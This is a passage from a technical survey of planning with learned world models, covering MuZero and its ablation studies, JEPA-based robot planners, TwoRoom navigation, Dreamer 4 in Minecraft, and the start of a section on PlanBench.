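evaluate:  p¹, v¹ = f(s¹)
```

The networks h and g make up the world model, and f guides the search. AlphaZero used the rules to work out the next position, the legal moves and the end of the game. MuZero uses the real game only to find the legal moves in the current position. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the learned p to give illegal moves almost no probability. The search can continue past the end of a game, where v should keep predicting the final result.

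The search runs a fixed number of trials, which MuZero's developers call simulations. Each one starts at the current hidden state and moves down the tree. At every node, it picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average return of earlier simulations that took action a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P(a) is the probability that the policy gives it. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the action at this node, and N is the sum of these counts over all actions. The factor c equals 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652), which rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 simulations.

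Suppose a node has three actions and the search has passed through it nine times. Then √N is 3, and the scores are as follows.

| Action | Average return Q | Policy P | Times tried | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

A has a better average than B and the policy gives it a higher probability, but the search selects B because A has had six of the nine simulations. If the policy had given C a probability of 0.02, C's bonus would be only 0.04 and the search would rarely return to it.

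The simulation continues this way until it reaches an action no earlier simulation has tried. There it calls g once to get a reward and a new hidden state, calls f once to get a policy and a value, and adds the new node to the tree. It then adds the rewards along its path to the value at the end, discounting later amounts, and updates every average on the path. If the result for B is 0.25, B's average falls to (2 × 0.55 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.45 and its score to 0.75. A now has the highest score, at 0.88, so the next simulation takes A.

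MuZero runs 800 simulations for each move in the board games and 50 in the Atari games. It then chooses a real action at random, favoring the actions that the search tried most often.

### How the search trains the model

Like AlphaGo Zero, MuZero searches before every move of its practice games and learns from the results. For each move, it stores the observation, the action, the reward, the share of simulations that went to each possible action (π), and the search's estimate of the position's value.

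In training, MuZero takes a position from a stored game, encodes it, and runs g through the next five actions that it really played. At each of these imagined steps, it compares three predictions with the record. The total error is

Σₖ [ error(rₖ, reward received) + error(vₖ, z) + error(pₖ, π) ]

plus a small penalty on large weights. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari games, which can last 30 minutes, z is the sum of the next few real rewards and the search's own estimate of what follows. Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce this error.

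MuZero's search trains the world model as well as the policy and value predictions that guide the search, which were all that search trained in AlphaGo Zero. Training adjusts the dynamics function only to bring the rewards, values and policies computed from its hidden states closer to their targets, not to match a correct next state. The policy target comes directly from the search.

The resulting model can be very good. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Go with searches that lasted about 0.1 seconds, then gave it up to 10 seconds per move. It gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero did with the real rules. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), a later summary for general readers, reports a gain of more than 1,000 Elo points as search time rose from 0.1 to 50 seconds, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional. People who think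 search is easy once the model is good can cite this result, because a fixed search program played better when given far more computation than it had in training.

MuZero's median score in Atari games was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for the best earlier program, which had no world model. But unlike in Go, extra search at test time helped only slightly, and the benefit stopped at about 100 simulations. The policy network also played well with no search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari games than in Go, and that by the end of training the policy had already learned most of what search could add.

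### Predicting rewards instead of screens

MuZero isn't trained to predict the next screen image or board position, so its hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't help predict rewards, values and policies. In a racing game that scores only distance, for example, the hidden state doesn't need to include the billboards beside the road.

Researchers call the underlying idea value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent for a policy if following that policy in the model brings the same expected total reward, from every state, as following it in the real environment. The model's internal states need not resemble real ones. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model guarantees optimal planning if it is value-equivalent for every deterministic policy, meaning every fixed rule for choosing actions. But MuZero trains only on data from the policies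 it has followed so far.

Value equivalence saves a lot of effort because predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation and most pixels don't matter. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) seeks mathematical guarantees for this kind of learning in linear systems with quadratic costs, where planning takes very little computation. But the model still learns from the costs of one particular task, which is the feature that matters most here.

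MuZero's objective is built into its world model as well as its search guidance, which limits what MuZero can show about the original claim. Part of the claim's appeal is that the same model and search should work for any new goal. But if someone asked the racing program to count red billboards, its model might contain nothing about them, and no search could recover the missing information.

### Removing search from different parts of the system

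Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what the search contributes. They used eight tasks:

- two Atari games, Ms. Pacman and Hero, and Minipacman, a simple maze game that generates new mazes
- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can be impossible to undo
- Go on a small 9 × 9 board
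- three simulated control tasks, in which the program swings up a double pendulum (Acrobot), makes a cheetah run and makes a humanoid stand up

Researchers trained versions of MuZero that used deep search for only some purposes. The scores below are medians across the tasks, on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and the full system gets 100%.

| Where the system uses deep search | Score |
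|---|---|
| Nowhere (training looks one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes in training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions at test time | 100% |

Search helps training by giving the policy better moves to imitate and by leading the program into more useful situations to learn from. Cheetah, Sokoban and Go benefited more from the better moves, and the other five tasks benefited more from the more useful situations. With both benefits, the trained policy reached 90.3% without searching at test time, so most of the planning in these tasks took place during training.

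Results differed widely between tasks, which the medians don't show. Search at test time was crucial in Acrobot and Go but added little in the other tasks. In Hero and Minipacman, the system did best when it used deep search only to choose actions during training, so more search was not always better, even during training.

Hamrick and colleagues also limited how far ahead the search could look during training. Looking two steps ahead was enough for good results in most tasks and reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees still helped in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot. A simpler search, which compares actions carefully only at the first step and then samples them from the policy, did as well as the full method in every task except Go. These results support the view that planning can be simple, but the simple searches still relied on a learned policy and value function.

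The next experiments removed some of that help by using breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and expands every action at one depth before going deeper. Hamrick and colleagues' version then chooses the action with the highest value found. This is close to the loop that makes the original claim attractive, since it checks every option and keeps the best. When they gave it to trained MuZero programs, performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when they replaced the learned model with the exact simulator.

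In Sokoban, which has five actions, breadth-first search with five simulations tries each action once and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Even with the exact simulator, which predicts every next state correctly, the program did much worse than when it followed its policy without search. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to the value function, which had learned from states the policy tends to reach, so its estimates were unreliable after actions the policy would hardly ever take. Because the search picks the highest estimate, one large overestimate can make it choose a bad action.

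The collapse shows that a planner can fail badly even when its predictions of the next state are perfect. It does not show that breadth-first search can never work. A search that reached the end of each puzzle would need no value function, and a value function trained on a wider range of moves might not have failed. The exact simulator also helped MuZero's normal tree search only slightly, raising the median score by about 2 percentage points over the baseline. Only Ms. Pacman improved dramatically, more than doubling its score with 625 simulations, but there the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

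With the learned model, the median score was 4.7 points lower with 625 simulations per move than with the usual, much smaller search. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors in the model may have accumulated as the search went deeper.

A separate planner might help in situations that the policy's training did not cover. To test this, Hamrick and colleagues trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones. Search in the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. The exact simulator helped more, especially for programs trained on few mazes, but they still scored far below what direct training on the new mazes would achieve. Hamrick and colleagues point out that if the policy and value function fail in new situations, search fails too, but if they work there, it is unclear why the system needs a model.

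### Where the learned model is accurate

He and colleagues examined the model itself. They trained 80 MuZero programs on three games without randomness: Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole; Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land; and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions actually earned.

Over one or two steps, the model predicted the value of the policy that had produced its training data almost exactly. Its errors grew steadily with the horizon, so the model was not value-equivalent even for this policy. The errors also grew as the actions became less typical of that policy. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training badly mispredicted the value of the better policies that the same program would follow later. A planner that uses such a model to search for better policies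 will have trouble identifying them.

He and his colleagues then ran the program's search with and without guidance from its policy, giving every action the same prior probability in the unguided search. Both times, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model to isolate the model's contribution. Unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than it did with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

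When the policy guided the search, planning in the learned model improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. Guidance helps partly because the search spends less time on bad moves. He et al. found a second benefit, which doesn't exist when the search uses the exact rules. The policy gives higher probability to actions it has often taken, and the model predicts the results of those actions well. In Cart Pole, they measured smaller prediction errors on the sequences visited by guided search than on those visited by unguided search.

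Bounding a model's error in predicting a plan's total reward shows why the horizon matters so much. Suppose the plan has H steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model gives the correct reward for each state and action. Suppose also that, after the same action in the same state, the model's next state differs from the real one with probability at most e.

The first reward is right, because the current state is known. The second depends on one predicted transition. That prediction is wrong with probability at most e, and a wrong state changes the reward by at most 1, so the expected second reward is off by at most e. The third reward depends on two transitions and is off by at most 2e, and so on. The errors add up to at most

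e · (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = e · H(H − 1) / 2.

With e = 0.01 and a horizon of 10, this allows an error of 0.45 out of a possible total of 10. With a horizon of 100, ten times as long, the allowed error is 110 times as large, at 49.5 out of 100.

Real cases can come close to this bound. For example, a robot might earn 1 point per step but have a 1% chance after each step of falling into a pit, where it earns nothing more. If the model leaves out the pit, it predicts 100 points for a 100-step plan, while the true average is about 63. For a ten-step plan, it predicts 10 points, and the true average is about 9.6. In other tasks, errors cancel out or the system recovers from them, and the total error stays well below the bound.

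A value function can reduce the damage. Suppose the planner looks only two steps ahead and uses a value function for the other 98 steps. The damage from the model's mistakes is then at most 0.01 for the second reward plus 0.02 × 98 = 1.96 if the value function is applied to the wrong state, for a total of 1.97 instead of 49.5. The value function's own errors add to this, and training has to keep them small. The smaller bound may partly explain why two-step search did so well for Hamrick and colleagues. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) takes the same approach, using a shallow tree search at test time to keep the model's errors from accumulating.

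The bound assumes that e is the same for every action. He et al. found that it varies between actions, and an unguided search explores the actions where e is largest.

### Learning from two simulations

MuZero does not necessarily need a large search. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) showed that it needed many simulations partly because of a flaw in how it selected actions. Suppose the policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true values are 0, 0 and 1. Acting on the policy alone earns 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable actions earns 0, so training on its result would make the policy worse.

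Their version, Gumbel MuZero, adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each action's probability and tries the actions with the highest sums. This is equivalent to sampling actions from the policy without repeats. It then adds a term to each sum for the value the search found for that action, and picks the action with the highest total. In the example, two draws include the third action about 49% of the time, so the search earns up to 0.49. Danihelka and colleagues proved that this method does at least as well as the policy on average, however few simulations it runs, if the values it finds are correct.

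On 9 × 9 Go, the original MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. Danihelka and colleagues tested the strength of all programs at 800 simulations per move, so the result shows that training needs little search per move, but not whether strong Go play also needs little. On Ms. Pacman, Gumbel MuZero learned and played with two simulations per move.

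Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023), in *MiniZero*, compared these methods independently and got more mixed results. On 9 × 9 Go, Gumbel MuZero with two simulations was the weakest of six programs, perhaps because so little search didn't give it enough to learn a model from. On Othello, given the same training time, a version with the real rules and two simulations per move became about as strong as one with 200, but it used the time saved on each move to play more games and went through 16 times as many training steps.

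The best time to search also depends on how good the policy and value estimates that guide it are. Wu and colleagues used very few simulations early in training and up to 200 near the end. On both board games, this produced stronger programs than spreading the same total evenly. Early in training, the estimates are poor, and searching with them can make decisions worse.

MuZero with 50 simulations scored best in 40 of the 57 Atari games. In Centipede it scored 49,823, about five times as much as Gumbel MuZero with two simulations. But more search sometimes hurt. In Gravitar, where the surroundings change unpredictably, the model's predictions diverged further from the real game as the tree grew deeper. In Phoenix, the program with 50 simulations learned to avoid the enemy boss because approaching it was deadly. It stayed at the edge of the screen, where it survived for a long time but scored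 little. The program with two simulations kept making the mistake of approaching the boss, and learned how to beat it.

*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that matches MuZero's results on Atari games without deep search, choosing actions directly from its policy network. The program still learns a model, which gives the network extra training and lets the program look one step ahead when it updates its policy. According to He and colleagues, MuZero's own model may help largely by improving how the network represents values and policies, and less by supporting a search for better plans.

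### Recent successors

More recent systems still design the guidance and the search to fit each other. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) extends the method to robot-like bodies, whose joints can move by any amount. Earlier versions of MuZero for such tasks sampled several actions from a bell-curve policy, used search to pick the best one, and trained the policy toward it. That action usually lies away from the center of the curve, so training tends to widen the curve as well as move it, which leaves the policy noisier than it should be.

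The new system divides each joint's range into a fixed set of settings, so that the policy can represent the search's choice exactly. Ten settings for each of 21 joints would give 10²¹ combinations, too many to list, so the policy treats each joint separately and the search evaluates a few complete combinations. The search repeats this over several rounds, always keeping the best combination found. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* reports the best overall results to date on two standard collections of control tasks, DMControl and HumanoidBench. Search is guaranteed to improve on the policy if the value estimates are reliable, and extra rounds cannot lose the best candidate as long as the scores stay fixed, but neither guarantee ensures better real performance.

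Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, took published world models for visual control tasks, with their usual planners, and looked for the smallest tested search that kept success close to its normal level. This ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the usual search, depending on the model and the task. The lowest figure came from INTACT, which learns to propose actions directly and uses search only to refine them. On three of four tasks, it needed one round of 300 candidate plans instead of 30 rounds. On one of these, Reacher, the smaller search succeeded every time and the full search 85% of the time. LeWM, which has no such learned proposal, needed 80% of the full search on the same task. The comparison isn't controlled, since the models differ in other ways, but it fits the pattern in MuZero, where search adds little when the guidance is good.

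*Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) reports something similar for language-model agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The best results came from a system that used tree search with a world model, was trained on the world model's predictions, and adjusted how far it looked ahead. Neither the search nor the training was sufficient by itself.

### Can the parts be learned separately?

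MuZero's planner was easy to program. The search takes perhaps a page or two of code, is the same for Go and Atari games, and worked with a learned model almost as it had with exact rules. Even a shallow search with a few simulations can be enough if a good policy and value function have already been trained.

MuZero's search depended mostly on its policy and value function, which it learned by searching through millions of positions. When Hamrick and colleagues and He and colleagues removed some of that guidance, the search often failed. A more accurate world model would fix some of the failures in He and colleagues' experiments, since unguided search did better with the true rules. It would not have helped the breadth-first search, which already used the exact simulator.

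*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes planning and representation learning in MuZero as tightly integrated. This is true of MuZero, but it doesn't prove that other systems must integrate them. Nobody designed MuZero's parts to work alone, and a value function trained for one kind of search is unlikely to suit every other kind. MuZero's model also learned from a single reward and from the behavior of one improving policy. He et al. suggest that models trained to predict observations, or to keep their hidden states consistent over time, might generalize better from limited data. When Hamrick et al. added observation prediction to MuZero, the model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

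That experiment still trained everything together on one task's rewards. The original claim is about a model trained without a particular goal and only later connected to a planner. Testing it requires a system that learns to predict first and receives its goal when planning starts.

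## Robots and navigation: planning with predicted internal states

In Yann LeCun's proposed architecture, a system first learns to predict and receives its goal only when it has to act. Researchers have built several systems of this kind for robots and simulated mazes.

### LeCun's proposal

Meta AI presented the architecture in 2022, and three of its six modules do most of the planning. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module turns those states into a single number, a level of discomfort. The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted discomfort and outputs its first action. Part of the cost module is fixed, such as a penalty for damage to the machine. The rest is a trainable critic, which estimates future discomfort and so serves as a value function. The other modules estimate the current state,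 store past states with their discomfort levels, and set up the system for each new task.

In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) compare this cycle to model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first part and plans again. Engineers usually write the controller's model themselves, whereas LeCun's system learns it. The system's modules are also differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in each action would affect the objective it minimizes, and improve the plan without trying the actions in reality.

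LeCun tends to describe planning as something that follows once the model exists. In a conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, in *Learning Abstractions*), he says that with a world model one can specify a target state and let an optimization procedure work out the actions. In his lecture slides (LeCun, 2026, in *World Models*), he advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favor of model predictive control, except when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome. They would then use reinforcement learning to correct the world model or the critic.

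*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) lists problems still to be solved, including planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain. The same slides use a trip from an office in New York to Paris to explain why planning needs several levels. At ten decisions per second, a ten-hour trip would take 360,000 decisions, far too many for one search. A person first plans to reach the airport and catch a plane, then how to find a taxi, then how to stand up from the chair. Each level sets a goal for the level below. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun says that nobody knows how to train a system to learn suitable levels. He adds that people mostly learn their high-level plans from others rather than inventing them.

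The world model he favors is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called the internal state. A predictor learns to output the next internal state from the current one and the action. Unlike a video generator, a JEPA can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of individual leaves. But if the encoder gave every image the same numbers, the predictions would always be correct but useless, so training must also keep the internal states varied.

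### The cross-entropy method

To give such a system a goal, a person can show it a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns the picture into an internal state, and the objective is the distance between that state and the one the model predicts at the end of a plan. Many of these systems minimize it with the cross-entropy method, which *RoboJEPA* (2026) counts among the workhorses of action search:

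```
1. Give each action in the plan a bell curve with mean 0 and a wide spread.
2. Draw N action sequences from these curves.
3. Run the world model on each sequence to predict its final state.
4. Keep the K sequences whose final states are closest to the goal's.
5. Set each curve to the mean and spread of those K. Return to step 2.
6. After R rounds, carry out the start of the average plan, then replan.
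```

Suppose a robot's gripper has to move 10 cm to the right in one action. In the first round, the planner draws six moves: −6, −3, −1, 2, 4 and 7 cm. The best two are 4 and 7, so the next curve has a mean of 5.5 and a spread of 1.5. If the best two draws in the second round are 7 and 8, the mean rises to 7.5 and the spread falls to 0.5. The third round might give a mean of 8.2 and a spread of 0.2. The spread is then so small that the search will probably settle near 8.5 instead of 10. Real planners reduce this risk by drawing hundreds of candidates and keeping dozens.

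The method needs N × R × H predictions per plan, where H is the horizon, so planning time depends heavily on the world model's speed.

### A robot arm and a picture of the goal

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, tested this combination on real robots. The researchers first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then left the encoder unchanged and trained a predictor on about 62 hours of recordings in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. The training used no rewards and no information about what the people were trying to do or whether they succeeded. The researchers called the resulting world model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". Each action is seven numbers that describe the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

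The researchers used it, without further training, to control robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the recordings. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, which they had adapted to recordings from the same collection. The table gives average success rates over ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC with planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
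| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The planner looked only one step ahead and ran ten rounds of 800 candidates, or 8,000 predictions per action, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card. The researchers also connected the same planner to Cosmos, a world model based on video generation. With Cosmos, planning took 4 minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, so each prediction was about 150 times slower, and the robot failed every pick-and-place trial. A pick-and-place attempt lasts up to 18 actions, so planning one can take about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. The computation required for planning therefore depends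 partly on the world model, and using a model that predicts only internal states can greatly reduce it.

The robot had some human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, it received three pictures, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. It worked toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. A person had in effect already planned the task at a high level, so the search only had to find short movements between the pictures. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

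### Adding a second level

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested the V-JEPA 2-AC planner without the intermediate pictures. Given only a picture of the finished scene, the planner never succeeded at pick-and-place. The gripper often has to move away from its final position to fetch the object, which increases the distance to the goal picture. A planner that looks a short way ahead and minimizes that distance will not make the detour.

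The researchers solved this by training a second world model that predicts over longer stretches of time. For the robot, they took recorded segments of up to 4 seconds, picked three moments in each, and trained a network to compress the actions between one moment and the next into four numbers. The second model predicts the internal state at the next moment from the current state and those four numbers. The cross-entropy method first searches for a sequence of these compressed actions that leads to the goal. The first state that sequence is predicted to reach becomes the target for the ordinary planner, which works out the individual movements. Both levels plan again at every step.

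With this addition, the robot succeeded in 70% of attempts with a cup and 60% with a box. Its success at opening and closing drawers rose from 30% to 70%. The lower-level model had the same design and training data as in the comparison, so the improvement came from the second level.

In simulated tasks, the second level helped more when the goal was further away. When a T-shaped block had to reach a position 25 steps away, adding the second level raised the success rate only from 84% to 89%, but at 75 steps the rate rose from 17% to 61%. On the longest routes through unfamiliar mazes, it rose from 44% to 83%. The two-level planner also used as little as a third of the computation, and in the block task larger single-level models still succeeded less often.

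This result supports the view that planning is easy with the right model, because the search program is the same at both levels and the second model learned only to predict. But it also shows that accurate short-term prediction is not enough, and someone had to choose the second model's time scale. The two levels span a few seconds, far less time than a trip to Paris. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains the levels together and also reports better results than single-level planning with a fraction of the computation. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies two-level planning in another model, cites recent evidence that searching with a limited number of samples can limit a system's performance even when its world model is strong.

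### TwoRoom: good predictions and a bad objective

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) examines a planner that failed at distant goals even though its world model was good enough. The obvious explanation for such a failure would have been accumulated error in the model.

The model was *LeWorldModel* (2026), a small JEPA by Lucas Maes, LeCun and colleagues, with 18 million parameters and an internal state of 192 numbers. The task, TwoRoom, is a very simple navigation problem in which a point moves on a flat floor through two rooms joined by one door, and nothing happens at random. Even so, the model originally reached only about 87% of goals, against 97–100% for rival methods, as Singh notes in an earlier reproduction, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026). Singh trained new versions of the model for that reproduction for about six dollars each.

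The planner used the cross-entropy method, with 30 rounds of 300 candidates and a horizon of 25 steps. With one of Singh's versions, it reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

Singh first checked the predictor by running it forward on recorded actions and comparing its internal states with those of the real images. The baseline assumed that nothing moves. The model's error was 9% of the baseline's after 25 steps and 19% after 75. Because the planner had not chosen these actions, the test alone does not prove that the model was reliable during planning.

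The problem was the planner's objective, which was the squared distance between internal states. For a goal 100 steps away, a 25-step plan ends well short of it, so the planner has to use this measure to pick the most promising of many unfinished routes. Singh compared the distance between internal states with the real distance for 7,140 pairs of positions.

| Real distance (arena units) | Average distance between internal states |
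|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Squaring these numbers does not change their order. Beyond about 80 units, the objective hardly varies with position, and beyond 120 it tends to fall as the point moves away from the goal. In 26 of the 37 failed attempts, the point ended up farther from the goal than it had started. Training kept the internal states varied and predictable but did not require the distances between them to match distances on the floor.

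The internal states still contained the missing information. A simple linear formula could recover the point's position from them almost perfectly. Singh therefore replaced the objective and left the model and the search unchanged. One replacement used the formula to convert each internal state into a position and measured the distance between positions. The other was a small network that estimated how many steps apart two states were. It learned this from pairs of images in the same recording, without position data. The table shows success at goals 100 steps away, with 50 attempts for each figure.

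| Objective | Singh's version of the model | Original authors' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between internal states | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

With the learned objective, Singh's version also reached 98% of goals 25 steps away, so distance no longer affected its success rate. The predictor was the same one that had reached 26%, so it must have been accurate enough for the actions the planner chose. The learned objective did better than decoded positions, although it tracked straight-line distance less closely. Singh attributes this to the wall. Two points on either side of it can be close together but many steps apart. For pairs of positions equally far apart, the learned objective was on average 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while squared internal distance was 4% lower.

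The number of moves actually needed served the same purpose for the three blocks on the table. Singh's network is an approximate value function that takes the goal as an input, so one network works for every goal in the two rooms. It also took very little compute, since all of Singh's experiments ran on a laptop. But it estimates how long the recorded behavior took to get from one place to another, which may be a poor guide if that behavior wandered or never reached part of the environment.

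The original weights gave a different ranking, and the reason is only partly clear. Their predictor was less accurate, with a one-step error of 0.410 compared with 0.116. The learned objective had been trained on internal states of real images, but the planner applied it to predicted ones, where its average error rose from about 10 steps to 18. Singh then trained the objective on predicted states as well, which nearly closed that gap. The 34% in the table was measured after this change, so the gap cannot fully explain the ranking. The linear formula apparently works better with imperfect predictions.

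Singh also compared four sets of weights. The more closely a model's internal distance tracked real distance, the more often it reached distant goals. Lower prediction error did not consistently go with more success. Among the three models for which Singh gives an error, the least accurate (0.829) reached 80% of distant goals with the original objective, the most accurate (0.116) reached 26%, and the original weights (0.410) reached 14%. Singh describes the relation between accuracy and success as inverse, but the most accurate model did better than the less accurate original weights. The comparison can't identify the cause of these differences, because each model was trained only once and several settings differed between models.

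These results come from one very small environment, but the test isolates the effect of the objective unusually well because Singh changed nothing else. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) also describes results from planning by internal distance as promising but limited. The model alone did not supply what the search needed, though a defender of the original claim can point out that the search program needed no changes and the repair took little effort.

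### How a search finds mistakes

In Tian and colleagues' Wall task, errors in the world model misled the search, while in TwoRoom the predictions were adequate but the objective was wrong. The two failures have a similar mechanism, and a simple calculation shows why good average accuracy does little to prevent them.

Suppose a world model is right about 999 of every 1,000 action sequences. For the remaining one, it wrongly predicts that a robot arm will pass through a table and end exactly at the goal. A planner that samples 300 random sequences has a 26% chance of including at least one of these errors, and a planner that samples 9,000 almost certainly will. The impossible sequence gets the best score, so the planner keeps it and draws similar candidates in the next round. A smaller search might have missed the error and returned a plan that worked.

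An error in the objective has the same effect. If moving the point away from a distant goal lowers the objective, an efficient search will find routes that lead away from it. Replacing a faulty objective with a learned one can introduce new errors for the search to find. This may have happened with the original LeWorldModel weights.

Most remedies keep the search close to behavior the model has learned from. For V-JEPA 2-AC, the researchers limited each action to about 13 cm because the recordings contained few larger movements. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* restricts the compressed actions to the range that occurred in training. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains one network both to predict the next internal state and to propose plausible actions, which the planner then evaluates with the world model. It succeeded on 89.7% of tasks that involve contact with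 objects, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPA planners, and on 46.2% of goals 100 steps away, compared with 10.9%. Planning was also 32 times faster than with the cross-entropy method.

These proposals guide the search by narrowing it. A planner that considers only actions resembling its recordings is less exposed to the model's mistakes, but it is less likely to find a solution that nobody in the recordings used. That is a drawback for LeCun's goal of a system that can handle tasks it has not been given before.

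### Dreamer 4: practice inside the model

A planner that takes 16 seconds per action is usable for a slow robot arm. In the video game Minecraft, an experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to obtain a diamond. Planning those actions at 16 seconds each would take more than four days. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that does its planning beforehand by training a policy inside a learned world model. The policy then plays without any search.

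The world model makes up most of the system. It has 2 billion parameters and learned to predict video by training on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Hafner and colleagues used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's specialized TPU chips for training. They then taught the network to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as gathering materials and making tools.

In the last phase, the policy trains on sequences predicted by the world model. Each sequence starts from a recorded moment. The policy chooses actions, the world model predicts what happens next, and the reward predictor scores the result. A value function estimates the rewards beyond the end of the sequence. Training makes actions more likely if their results were better than the value function estimated, and less likely if they were worse.

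Hafner and colleagues updated only the policy and the value function in this phase, and left the large network unchanged. Updating everything brought small further gains but took more computation. So the policy added little to the size of the system, and most of the work of training it was running the world model, which takes four passes through a 1.6-billion-parameter network for every imagined frame.

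A policy that trains inside a model can exploit the model's errors, just as a search can. Hafner and colleagues therefore penalized the policy for moving too far from the version that imitated human players. They also trained the video predictions on randomly chosen clips rather than clips selected for task success, which could have made the predictions too optimistic.

The finished policy played for 60 minutes in each of 1,000 new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier system had learned to find diamonds from recordings alone. A policy that imitated the same players but started from Gemma 3, a general model trained on images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in imagination helped more at the harder stages. An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023),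 found diamonds without human recordings, but it learned from 100 million steps in the real game.

Dreamer 4's world model was much better than its predecessors. A person playing inside the simulated game completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. Yet the policy trained in it seldom reached the final goal, a diamond. This may be partly because the model keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds and sometimes changes items in the player's inventory without reason. Late rewards are also hard to learn from. Dreamer 4 multiplies the value of a future reward by 0.997 for each step of delay, so a reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds of play, counts for only about 5% of its full value, and a diamond 24,000 steps away would count for practically nothing.

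Hafner and colleagues dealt with the long horizon by giving the policy a fixed, ordered list of tasks, from the first materials to the diamond. The policy learned how to complete each task, but people had worked out the sequence, as with the robot arm's three pictures.

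## PlanBench and where language models' plans go wrong

A language model learns to predict text, and much of what people write describes actions and their results. A well-trained language model might therefore contain a rough world model of many everyday situations, while a robot arm's predictor covers only one. Researchers have argued for years over whether language models can also plan, and much of the early evidence comes from one benchmark, PlanBench.

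### How PlanBench works

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turns standard planning tasks into text. Its two domains, Blocksworld and Logistics, are of the kind used in the International Planning Competition, where classical planners compete. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities. A program generates each task in PDDL and fills in sentence templates to describe the actions, their conditions and effects, the starting state and the goal. Every prompt therefore contains a complete and exact world model in English, and usually one solved example.

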